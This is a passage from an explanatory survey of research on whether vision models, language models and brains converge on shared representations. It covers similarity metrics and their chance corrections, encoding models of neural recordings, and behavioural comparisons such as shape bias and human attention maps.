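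"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why scale should make models' representations more alike. A model that has to do more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, which is the contravariance principle again. A bigger model is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Larger networks may also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. The argument depends heavily on this last reason, because having fewer solutions doesn't by itself make them similar.

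Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For such a network, the ideal similarity between observations *a* and *b* is

log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] + a constant,

where P(*a*, *b*) is how often they occur together. If forks and knives each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 8%, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so the network should represent them as similar. Now suppose each event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one description. Images then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, and an image network and a text network will learn the same similarities. Colour provides some support for this. Language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and the researchers recovered roughly the same arrangement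 from how often colours occur together in photographs.

The argument strictly holds only if images and descriptions contain the same information. Huh and colleagues accept that they don't, since words can't fully convey a solar eclipse and it's hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They expect models to agree only as far as the two inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions improved the match. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging, but points out that in the mathematics they converge on a statistic of whatever process generated the data. In photographs, how often forks appear with knives depends on what people choose to photograph, as well as on where forks and knives are.

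### Correcting the scores for chance

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

Network width can inflate similarity scores because, with enough units and too few inputs, even random activity looks similar by chance. If two unrelated networks each consist of *d* independent random units, their CKA over *n* inputs is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 units each and 1,024 inputs, they would score about 0.5. Units in real networks are less independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The chance score for nearest neighbours depends instead on *n* and the number of neighbours compared, *k*, so width barely affects it.

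Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, and then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For measures with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

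(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ) if the real score *s* is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 and a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as in the original study. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models, as measured by CKA, fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were close to each other but not on how close they were, even within small neighbourhoods. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

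They describe the global trend as largely gone, which is fair for the size of the scores, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. The correction barely affects the original paper's main evidence, which used nearest neighbours. It mostly undermines the stronger conclusion that models are coming to share an entire geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in more than whether they capture global or local structure. CKA compares the sizes of similarities, while the nearest-neighbour measure considers only which items are near each other.

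### What happens with millions of images

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains just three captioned photographs of cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both place the other two among the neighbours of the third, because nothing else is close. If it contains thousands, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language model is one whose caption mentions the same make.

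*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more images and captions for the models to choose from. It mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images alone, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

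A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, since two unrelated models would almost never pick the same ten items out of 15 million. But two models with the same representation would agree however many items there were. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of 1 million and 15 million items, so the harder test doesn't explain the whole fall.

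Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing 1% of the items. At 15 million items, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include many items from a broad category such as cars. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction was agreement about broad categories.

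Whether more capable language models agree more with vision models also depends on how many neighbours are compared. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did when it used the nearest 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by science questions, general knowledge, arithmetic or logic, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The earlier trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text. They kept the vision model fixed, though, so they can't rule out that the trend would continue if both kinds of model improved together.

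Short captions could explain much of this, since a language model can't use a car's angle if the caption doesn't mention it. To test that, the researchers had Gemini, Google's AI model, write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer descriptions improved the match, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. With these longer descriptions, agreement between vision and language models was still only 51% to 58% of that between two vision models when measured by RSA, and 83% to 92% when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between images.

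This is good evidence that today's vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. It doesn't show that they would differ given the same information, because even 250 words can't record everything in a photograph. Huh and colleagues had anticipated such a limit but left open whether it matters in practice. They don't appear to have published a reply to Koepke and colleagues.

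The dispute is partly about what counts as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible criteria from weak to strong, with the Platonic claim at the top and the neighbour overlap that supports it near the bottom. On that reading, the critics and the claim's original proponents can accept the same measurements, and they disagree only about whether stronger models will meet any stricter criteria.

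### Whether shared structure does anything

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides more direct evidence than similarity scores, which can't show whether a network uses the structure they detect. For each word, it finds the direction of change in a language model's activity that most increases the tendency to produce that word, and it does the same for the categories of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up the two sets of directions. The paper also takes a word's direction from a text-only model, rotates it, and adds it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. That model's output then names a different object in that region.

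The result shows that some of the shared structure affects what models do. But directions for single words capture broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues also found agreement. The second model had also already learned to connect images with text.

Networks with similar designs can also produce similar activity before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the average similarity score (CKA) between language models fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after. A high score between two trained transformers is therefore weak evidence that both have learned the structure of the world, unless researchers also report the score for untrained versions.

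### Which features vision models share

A single similarity score for two models doesn't show in what ways their representations are alike. To find out, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the representations of 162 vision models. They gave each model 22,248 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object and measured how similar its responses were for every pair. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 *dimensions*, each a list of non-negative weights, one per photograph. One dimension might have high weights for photographs of animals, another for red things.

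They matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is the average of

cos²(*w*, *w*′) = (*w* · *w*′)² / (‖*w*‖² ‖*w*′‖²)

over all the other models, where *w* is its list of weights and *w*′ is its match, with a correction for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model had the same dimension. The real scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension fell well short of what the method could detect.

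People then looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and said what those photographs had in common. For the least universal dimensions, 78% of the answers were that the photographs had nothing recognisable in common. For the most universal dimensions, only 4% were, and 80% of those dimensions reflected a kind of object or another shared meaning, sometimes along with a shared appearance. People find the universal dimensions easiest to understand, but removing one reduced the accuracy of a model's reconstructed similarities by only about as much as removing an idiosyncratic one. A researcher who studied only the shared, readable dimensions would therefore miss a large part of how each model organises images.

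Mahner and colleagues next looked for the cause of the sharing by comparing models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Effect on universality |
|---|---|
| Architecture (64 models) | No significant effect |
| Size of the ImageNet training set (12 models) | No significant effect |
| Learning with or without captions (9 models) | No significant effect |
| Visual task, with the same architecture and images (23 models) | Large effect, with recognising objects and scenes highest |
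| Number of parameters (162 models) | Almost no correlation |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality, though some of the groups of models they compared are too small to rule out a moderate effect, particularly the nine models in the caption comparison. Universality differed most clearly with what the models had to learn, which fits the function-space view well. The models trained on single visual tasks, such as removing noise or estimating depth, all had low universality. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored about half as much as models trained on varied objects. They found no effect of model size, which is some evidence against the claim that scale drives convergence, although Huh and colleagues measured shared neighbours, not the recurring dimensions measured here.

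Shared architecture can't be the whole explanation, because untrained vision networks scored close to zero. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, partly because models with more of them also better predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex. But universality rose in eight of nine models that developers had further trained to match human judgements of similarity. This rise would also make sense if the shared dimensions reflected a human way of dividing up the world.

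### Systems trained on other data

Ordinary vision and language models make it hard to separate those explanations because, as Bosch and colleagues point out, people took the photographs and chose what to name in them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could lead models to converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Mahner and colleagues say that their models are biased towards tasks people find useful.

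Scientific data offer a way to reduce this influence. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models that learned separately to predict how atoms interact. Each developed its own internal coordinates, but when the researchers converted these to a common system, the same chemical organisation, resembling the periodic table, appeared in all seven. This organisation did not come from photographers or caption writers, so the world can evidently produce agreement without human categories. However, all seven models were trained for essentially the same task, and the function-space view would also predict agreement in that case. *The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, proposes astronomy as another test, because astronomers can compare what the models learn with physical properties of galaxies that they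 already know how to measure.

Comparing systems that do different jobs would be a stronger test of the convergence view. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that have to do many tasks well, and accept that a program for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common. Systems that learn by acting are closer to animals, but researchers have barely compared them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the consequences of actions. The agreement among vision and language models is therefore a reasonable guide to future models trained on human photographs and text, but a much poorer guide to robots that learn mostly from their own movements.

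## Comparisons of artificial networks with brain recordings

Researchers can read the activity of every unit in an artificial network exactly, as often as they like, but brains are much harder to measure. In monkeys, electrodes record a small sample of neurons. In people, most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Several of the studies below use the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, seeing each one up to three times. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, describe it as the largest fMRI dataset on how people see natural scenes. Its voxels are 1.8 mm wide, so at the neuron density Hasson and colleagues give for human cortex, each voxel combines the activity of nearly 300,000 neurons.

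### How an encoding model works

Building an encoding model, which predicts a brain's activity from a network's, takes four steps:

1. An animal or a person looks at a set of pictures while researchers record the responses.
2. The researchers give the network the same pictures and save the activity of one of its layers.
3. For each neuron or voxel, they find the weighted sum of the units' activities that best fits its responses to most of the pictures.
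4. They use this sum to predict the responses to the remaining pictures, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

If the units' activities are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the predicted response is

ŷ = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

A layer may have thousands of units while the experiment has only a few hundred pictures, in which case many sets of weights fit perfectly. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

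Σ(*y* − ŷ)² + λΣ*w*²,

where *y* is the recorded response and λ sets how strongly the fit avoids large weights. The pictures held back for the last step reveal whether the fit learned anything general.

Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1, because a brain never responds to the same picture in exactly the same way twice. Suppose a neuron's responses to a set of pictures correlate at 0.5 between the first and second showing. Then half the variance in its responses comes from the pictures, and the rest is noise that no model could predict. A model that got the first half exactly right would still correlate at only √0.5, or 0.71, with a single showing. This best possible score is the *noise ceiling*. To allow for it, researchers can calculate

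share of explainable variance = *r*² / ρ,

where *r* is the model's correlation with the recordings and ρ is the correlation between showings. A model with an *r* of 0.5 explains 25% of all the variance in this example, but half of what any model could explain.

Averaging several showings raises the ceiling. With *n* showings, ρ becomes *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is 0.75 for three showings. The same model would then correlate at 0.61 with the recordings, but it would still explain half of the explainable variance. Raw scores from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless both experiments report a ceiling. Bosch and colleagues point out that current networks rarely reach the ceiling, so the networks miss something that people's brains have in common.

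### What a good prediction leaves open

Suppose a neuron in a monkey responds only to an object's shape, while a network has one unit for shape and another for texture, and its output depends almost entirely on texture. A fit that predicts the neuron from the network's units can give the texture unit a weight of zero and still predict the neuron perfectly. The network would get a perfect score even though its output depends mostly on texture. Predicting the network's units from the neuron would expose the difference, because the neuron's responses couldn't predict the texture unit.

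A linear fit can also undo the stretching and rotation that distinguished the copying networks described earlier. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, note that linear encoding, RSA and CKA all ignore how individual neurons are tuned, and they question whether that tuning is arbitrary. If it isn't, a network could match a brain on all these measures and still differ from it in an important way.

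A high score on new pictures shows that the network's activity contains much of the information that the neurons' responses depend on, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Recognising a face under different lighting takes far more than a weighted sum of pixels, so the network must have done most of the computation. Researchers can also use such a model without knowing why it succeeds. For instance, they can use it to find pictures that should excite a particular neuron, then show them to the animal.

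The score doesn't show that the network obtains the information by the same steps as the brain. For example, a linear fit could predict a clock network's circles from a pizza network's, even though the two add differently. The score also doesn't guarantee that the model can predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as line drawings or artificial patterns, because the held-back photographs usually come from the same collection as those used for fitting. Chen and Bonner say it's an open question whether their findings extend to drawings.

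### Networks trained on tasks as models of the visual cortex

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) explain in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* why this result changed vision science. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the IT cortex, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain by improving object recognition.

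The classifier may have done better because it had more data to learn from, since labelled photographs were plentiful and neural recordings were scarce. Linsley and colleagues also say that networks trained without labels have since done well, which makes it less clear that training on classification was crucial.

For simpler systems, such as a salamander's retina, networks trained from scratch on recordings can reproduce the responses without first being trained on a task. Researchers then examined the units in these networks, a step that an encoding score leaves out, and worked out possible mechanisms for poorly understood effects, such as how the retina anticipates motion.

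Neuroscientists built Brain-Score, an online leaderboard, to compare models of the visual system. Anyone can submit a network, and Brain-Score tests it on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour. For recordings from IT cortex, it reduces each layer's activity to fewer dimensions, fits a linear model to predict the recordings, and reports the best layer's score. The leaderboard also lists many networks' accuracy on ImageNet, so researchers could check whether better classifiers were better models of the brain.

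### Better classifiers that predict neurons worse

Linsley and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with how well they predicted Brain-Score's recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neural scores rose with accuracy until networks classified about 70% of the photographs correctly. At that point, the best networks explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses. As accuracy improved further, the best neural scores fell.

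Part of the fall in neural scores after the peak could reflect whether researchers designed the networks to match the brain. Linsley and colleagues drew the trend through the highest neural scores at each level of accuracy, and the network at the turning point came from a workshop paper about improving predictions of the visual cortex. Most highly accurate networks come from engineers who didn't have that aim.

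A second comparison largely avoids this problem. Monkeys looked at different places in natural photographs while electrodes recorded from the rear part of their IT cortex. The recordings produced a map of how strongly each part of a picture excited the neurons. Linsley and colleagues compared these recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. All the networks had the same final stage of training on ImageNet. Of these, 111 (30%) classified photographs within the range of human accuracy, and four did better than people.

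Again, neural prediction improved with accuracy at first, then got worse as accuracy rose further. This time the turning point was TResNet, which engineers had adapted to run efficiently on graphics chips. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that classifies photographs better than people, predicted the neurons only about as well as the much smaller MobileNetV3 from 2019. So the newest networks still partly resembled the IT cortex, but no more than networks from four years earlier.

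Linsley and colleagues then looked for features that could explain why some networks predicted neural responses better than others. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data made better predictions. Among the more accurate networks, nothing the researchers checked made a detectable difference, including architecture, the number of layers and parameters, and whether the network had trained on images from across the internet. They conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision.

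That conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. Failing to find an effect doesn't show there is none, and these factors describe a network's size and training data, not what it learned. But the result does count against the prediction that capable networks should become more brain-like as they grow, because increasing size and data stopped improving the match to these recordings.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) attributes this decline to accurate networks' increasing reliance on features people don't use, such as backgrounds and even watermarks. To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks to classify photographs while relying on the regions that people had marked as important. The retrained networks predicted IT neurons significantly better. The paper also cites evidence that networks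 predict neurons better after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool them.

These experiments tell us more about causes than the trend does. If changing a network's training goal makes it more like the brain, then its hardware and learning rule weren't what made it different, as the function-space view predicts. The alien-route view is consistent with the networks as they are, but it doesn't readily explain why they so easily become more like the brain.

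Linsley and colleagues would prefer networks to become brain-like without human markings. They propose training networks on realistic moving scenes that resemble an infant's experience, with goals closer to an animal's. This would be a good test of the function-space view, which predicts that such a network would match the brain better than one trained on internet photographs. The prediction has weak support so far, since they acknowledge that earlier, smaller attempts gave mixed results.

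### Human recordings without a decline

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used human data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with the fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.53, and between 0.46 and 0.53 on several other versions of the test. The gains in similarity became smaller as accuracy rose, but Shen and colleagues don't report a decline. They describe the pattern as convergent evolution, similar to how vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

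The two studies differ in several ways that could affect their results. Linsley and colleagues compared networks with electrode recordings from monkeys, using fitted predictions of neurons in one part of the visual system. Shen and colleagues used CKA to compare networks with human fMRI data from regions throughout the cortex. An fMRI voxel averages away differences between neighbouring neurons, so a network could stop matching individual neurons and still match voxels.

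The analysis by Shen and colleagues could also miss a decline. A correlation across all 594 models will be positive if a long rise outweighs a short fall at the end. Shen and colleagues summarise the relationship with a logarithmic curve, which can flatten but never turn downwards. Testing whether the best vision models are getting worse at matching people's brains would require analysing those models separately, ideally with both kinds of measure on both kinds of recording.

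Shen and colleagues also followed a few models during training and found that similarity to the brain rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to greater ability. The same order would also appear if a network learned broad distinctions first, such as animals versus buildings, and fMRI mostly detected those. Similarity would then rise early and level off while the network was still learning the details that improve its test results.

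The most striking result is a correlation of 0.89 between language models' ability and their similarity to the brain. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, while the language models received captions of them, so the result isn't about how brains process language. The language models were also more similar to the brain overall than the vision models were, even though the people were looking at pictures.

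One reason to doubt the result is that CKA rises with the width of a network, as Gröger and colleagues showed, and more capable language models are usually wider. Correcting for chance roughly halved a similar correlation in their study. How much this matters here depends on how many pictures each comparison included. Shen and colleagues stress that the pattern of scores was almost identical in every participant, with correlations of at least 0.997 for language models. But the pattern would also be the same in every participant if a model's width largely determined its score.

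### Dimensions that networks share with brains

Chen and Bonner looked at which parts of a network resemble the brain. They broke the activity of each layer down into principal components, combinations of units that vary independently across pictures, ranked by how much they vary. For each of these dimensions they calculated

- universality: the median correlation when they predicted it from the activity of each of the other networks
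- brain similarity: the average correlation when they predicted it from the fMRI responses of each of the eight people.

Both calculations used 872 photographs that all eight people had seen. The second predicts the network's responses from the brain's, which is the reverse of the usual encoding model. A feature that the network has and the brain lacks therefore can't go undetected, as it could in the example of shape and texture.

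Chen and Bonner applied this method to four groups of networks.

| Networks in the group | Number of dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same correlation, allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
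| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, meaning that they were peculiar to one network and the fMRI responses did not predict them. A small minority scored highly on both. Very few dimensions resembled the brain but appeared in only some of the networks, so the details of a network's architecture or task seem to have little effect on what it has in common with people.

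The untrained networks had the strongest correlation, which is a reason not to rely on that number. Random filters respond to simple properties such as brightness gradients, and these responses appear in every untrained network and to some extent in brains. Training raised the level of similarity. The most universal dimensions in trained networks were much easier to predict from brain activity than those in untrained networks. In the late layers of trained networks, these dimensions also grouped photographs by meaning, with clusters for people, sport, animals and food.

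When Chen and Bonner kept only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the visual cortex stayed about the same or improved slightly. They conclude that a small core of shared dimensions accounts for most of the measured similarity between networks and brains.

The brain itself may use many more dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about pictures is spread over a huge number of dimensions, most of which vary very little, and that people share these low-variance dimensions too. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) barely registers them. If one dimension varies ten times as much as another, it contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distances between responses. Five dimensions can therefore be enough to match the brain on RSA while leaving out most of what the brain represents.

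Networks and brains, like the vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues compared, may agree mainly on broad divisions, which are also the easiest to detect with fMRI.

Recordings from monkeys support the link between shared dimensions and brains. Among the 162 vision models that Mahner and colleagues studied, those with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the IT cortex (correlation 0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted activity better than the less universal half. But universality was almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) among the 101 models the researchers could check.

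This helps reconcile the evidence for convergence with the decline that Linsley and colleagues found. Networks can share a core with the brain without that core growing as they become better classifiers. Once a network has this core, further accuracy may come from features that the brain doesn't use. The core is good evidence for some convergence. But on the convergence view, greater capability should also bring systems closer together, and here it apparently didn't.

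The origin of the core is still uncertain. All these networks learned from photographs taken by people, but human habits in taking photographs can't fully explain why monkey brains agree with the networks too. However, a monkey's eyes and visual cortex are a lot like ours. In a preliminary comparison, Chen and Bonner found that networks trained on different kinds of image, including faces and places, still shared some dimensions, and that these were again the most brain-like. They warn that universality depends on which networks are compared. For example, if researchers trained every network to count red pixels, that dimension would be universal too.

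### How closely people match each other

Scores for how well networks match brains mean more when researchers can compare them with how well two people's brains match each other. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried to translate one person's fMRI responses into another's without using any pictures that both had seen.

They trained a separate encoder for each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each encoder compressed a response into a list of numbers that changed as little as possible when the person saw the same photograph again. They sorted each person's lists into clusters and matched clusters between people by comparing how the clusters were arranged. For example, if two clusters were close together and far from a third in one brain, they looked for three clusters with the same arrangement in the other. They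 used these matches to calculate a rotation that turned one person's lists into the other's, then refined it in small steps.

They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were not used in the fitting. They translated one person's response to a photograph and checked whether the closest response in the other person was to the same photograph. It was 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. When they combined all the rotations into one common coordinate system, the figure rose to 82%.

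They also fitted translations from four artificial networks to the brain data. For comparison, they fitted translations between pairs of people, using pictures that both people had seen. Each time, they tried a rigid fit, which is essentially a rotation, and a flexible fit, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

| Translation | Correct photograph, rigid fit | Correct photograph, flexible fit |
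|---|---|---|
| One person to another | 88% | 89% |
| DINOv2 (vision) to a person | 24% | 51% |
| CLIP (vision, trained with captions) to a person | 23% | 44% |
| ViT AugReg (vision) to a person | 29% | 41% |
| MiniLM (language) to a person | 8% | 11% |

Using the flexible fit instead of the rigid one made almost no difference to comparisons between people, but it more than doubled DINOv2's score. The network evidently contains much of the information in the brain data but weights parts of it differently than the brain does, and the flexible fit compensates for this. ViT AugReg ranks as the most brain-like network with the rigid fit and DINOv2 with the flexible one, so the winner of a leaderboard can depend on which fit its designers chose.

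This comparison probably exaggerates how much more networks differ from people than people differ from each other. Every person's data went through the same type of encoder with the same training goal, which may have made the people look more alike, but the networks' activity didn't go through one. The translations between people also used at most 485 shared pictures, far fewer than the translations from networks, so a flexible fit had less data to learn from. The researchers tested only the final layer of each network, which may not be its most brain-like layer.

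Marcos-Manchón and colleagues originally described people's representations as approximately isometric, meaning that the distances between responses are nearly the same in different brains. In a later version of the paper, they say this claim would need direct tests. Their caution is sensible, because finding the right photograph only requires its response to be closer than 514 others, and the distances can differ a good deal without changing which response is closest.

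### Language models and the brain

MiniLM did badly at identifying photographs, but it captured the overall arrangement of brain responses fairly well. A caption can show that a photograph is a beach scene without distinguishing it from other beach scenes. With the flexible fit, the RSA score between MiniLM's predictions and the brain data was 0.45, compared with 0.57 or 0.58 for the vision models.

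Other researchers have compared language models with fMRI recordings of people reading or listening. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2026), in *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of models and brains published between 2023 and 2025. They conclude that brains and models may share abstract structure. They also conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis and the idea that a model's middle layers contain richer and more general features than its first or last layers.

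Shen and colleagues found a similar peak in the middle layers of their language models. The function-space view could naturally explain this. A language model's early layers process individual tokens and its last layers predict the next token, and both jobs are specific to the model. The middle layers would have to represent what a passage is about, as a reader must. If this is right, language models should match brains most closely on the part of the task they share.

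High scores for predicting brain responses need more checking for language than for pictures, because words come in a meaningful order and fMRI is slow. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond, so consecutive recordings from the same story look alike whatever the words mean. If a researcher holds back a random tenth of the recordings for testing, nearly every held-back recording has neighbours in the data used for the fit. A network whose activity changes gradually through the text can then predict them by matching them to those neighbours, even if it represents no meaning. Holding back whole stories removes most of this advantage.

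A network can also score well because of simple properties of the text. For example, brain activity may build up over a sentence, and a language model's activity also varies with a word's position. A careful study therefore fits three models to the brain recordings, one using only simple properties such as sentence length and word position, one using only the network's activity, and one using both. If these explain 10%, 12% and 13% of the variance, the network adds only 3 percentage points to what the simple properties explain.

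Comparisons between large and small language models need a further control. A wider model gives the fit more activities to combine, which could improve the predictions even if the model hasn't learned anything more brain-like. Researchers can check this by fitting untrained models of the same sizes. If the untrained models improve with size as much as the trained ones do, the trend isn't evidence of convergence. If only the trained models improve, and they still do after researchers account for the simple properties, the case for the Platonic hypothesis is much stronger.

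## Behavioural tests on people and artificial networks

A network can predict brain recordings well without using the same information as the brain, so researchers also compare the answers that networks and people give. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two systems compute the same function. Suppose a person and a network each name 90 of 100 photographs correctly. They may get the same ten wrong, or they may have no mistakes in common, in which case they give different answers for 20 photographs.

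Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring *error consistency*, or how often two systems are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the mistakes in this example were unrelated, we would expect both to be right about 81 photographs and both wrong about one, an agreement of 82%. If they share five mistakes, they are both right about 85 and both wrong about five, so their agreement is 90% and their error consistency is 0.44. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* cites evidence that as networks have become more accurate, their errors have become more like people's, as the convergence view predicts.

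But ordinary photographs can't reveal every difference. In photographs, almost everything with the shape of an elephant also has an elephant's skin, so a network that relied on shape would nearly always give the same answer as one that relied on skin. To find out which feature a system uses, researchers need pictures that show one without the other, and these are necessarily unlike the training data.

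### Texture and shape

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on *cue-conflict* pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. These pictures are strange to people as well as to networks, so a difference in their answers can't simply mean that only the people had seen such things before. The usual score is

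shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds, but typically 0.2 to 0.4 for networks. Most people therefore go by the picture's shape and call it an aeroplane, while most networks go by its texture and call it an elephant.

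Geirhos and colleagues also reduced the difference by repainting the training photographs in unrelated styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Networks trained on the repainted images relied more on shape, so the original preference for texture was at least partly due to the training data. Ordinary photographs can be classified by either texture or shape, and the networks had come to rely more on texture while people relied more on shape.

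Newer networks still show texture bias. Lu and colleagues tested vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and models that handle both images and text, some trained on far more data than the networks of 2018. None reached the human range.

### Which parts of a picture people and networks use

Cue-conflict pictures test only the features that researchers thought to separate. The online game ClickMe collects broader evidence about how people recognise objects in ordinary photographs. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem most important for recognising the object. The game copies those parts onto a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is a network in ClickMe and another person in a related game, Clicktionary. Both games produce maps of how often players marked each part of a picture. ClickMe has maps for 196,499 photographs,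 and Clicktionary has more reliable maps for 200.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with 84 networks. For each photograph, they calculated how much a network's decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is a gradient like the one used in training, but for the pixels instead of the weights. They then correlated the ranking of the pixels in this map with their ranking in the human map. Maps from two halves of the players correlated at only 0.66, so they scored each network by

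alignment = correlation with the human maps / 0.66.

DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38%, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate in the study, classified 85.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, but its alignment was only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

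Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the human maps as a prediction for every photograph. This average map mostly favours the centre of the picture, yet only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher.

Linsley and colleagues later made a similar comparison with a different set of networks. The network that best matched the human maps explained about half of their variance. The match was steeply worse among more accurate networks, including those that equalled or exceeded human accuracy. They found a similar decline in how well networks predicted monkey neurons.

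The maps are an imperfect comparison because people marked what they thought would help a partner, whereas the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to pixels. Fel and colleagues therefore tested recognition directly. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels, with noise everywhere else. People had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The researchers gave the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Again, the networks that were most accurate on ImageNet tended to be less like people.

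They could reverse much of this divergence with a method they call *harmonisation*, which adds the human maps to the training goal:

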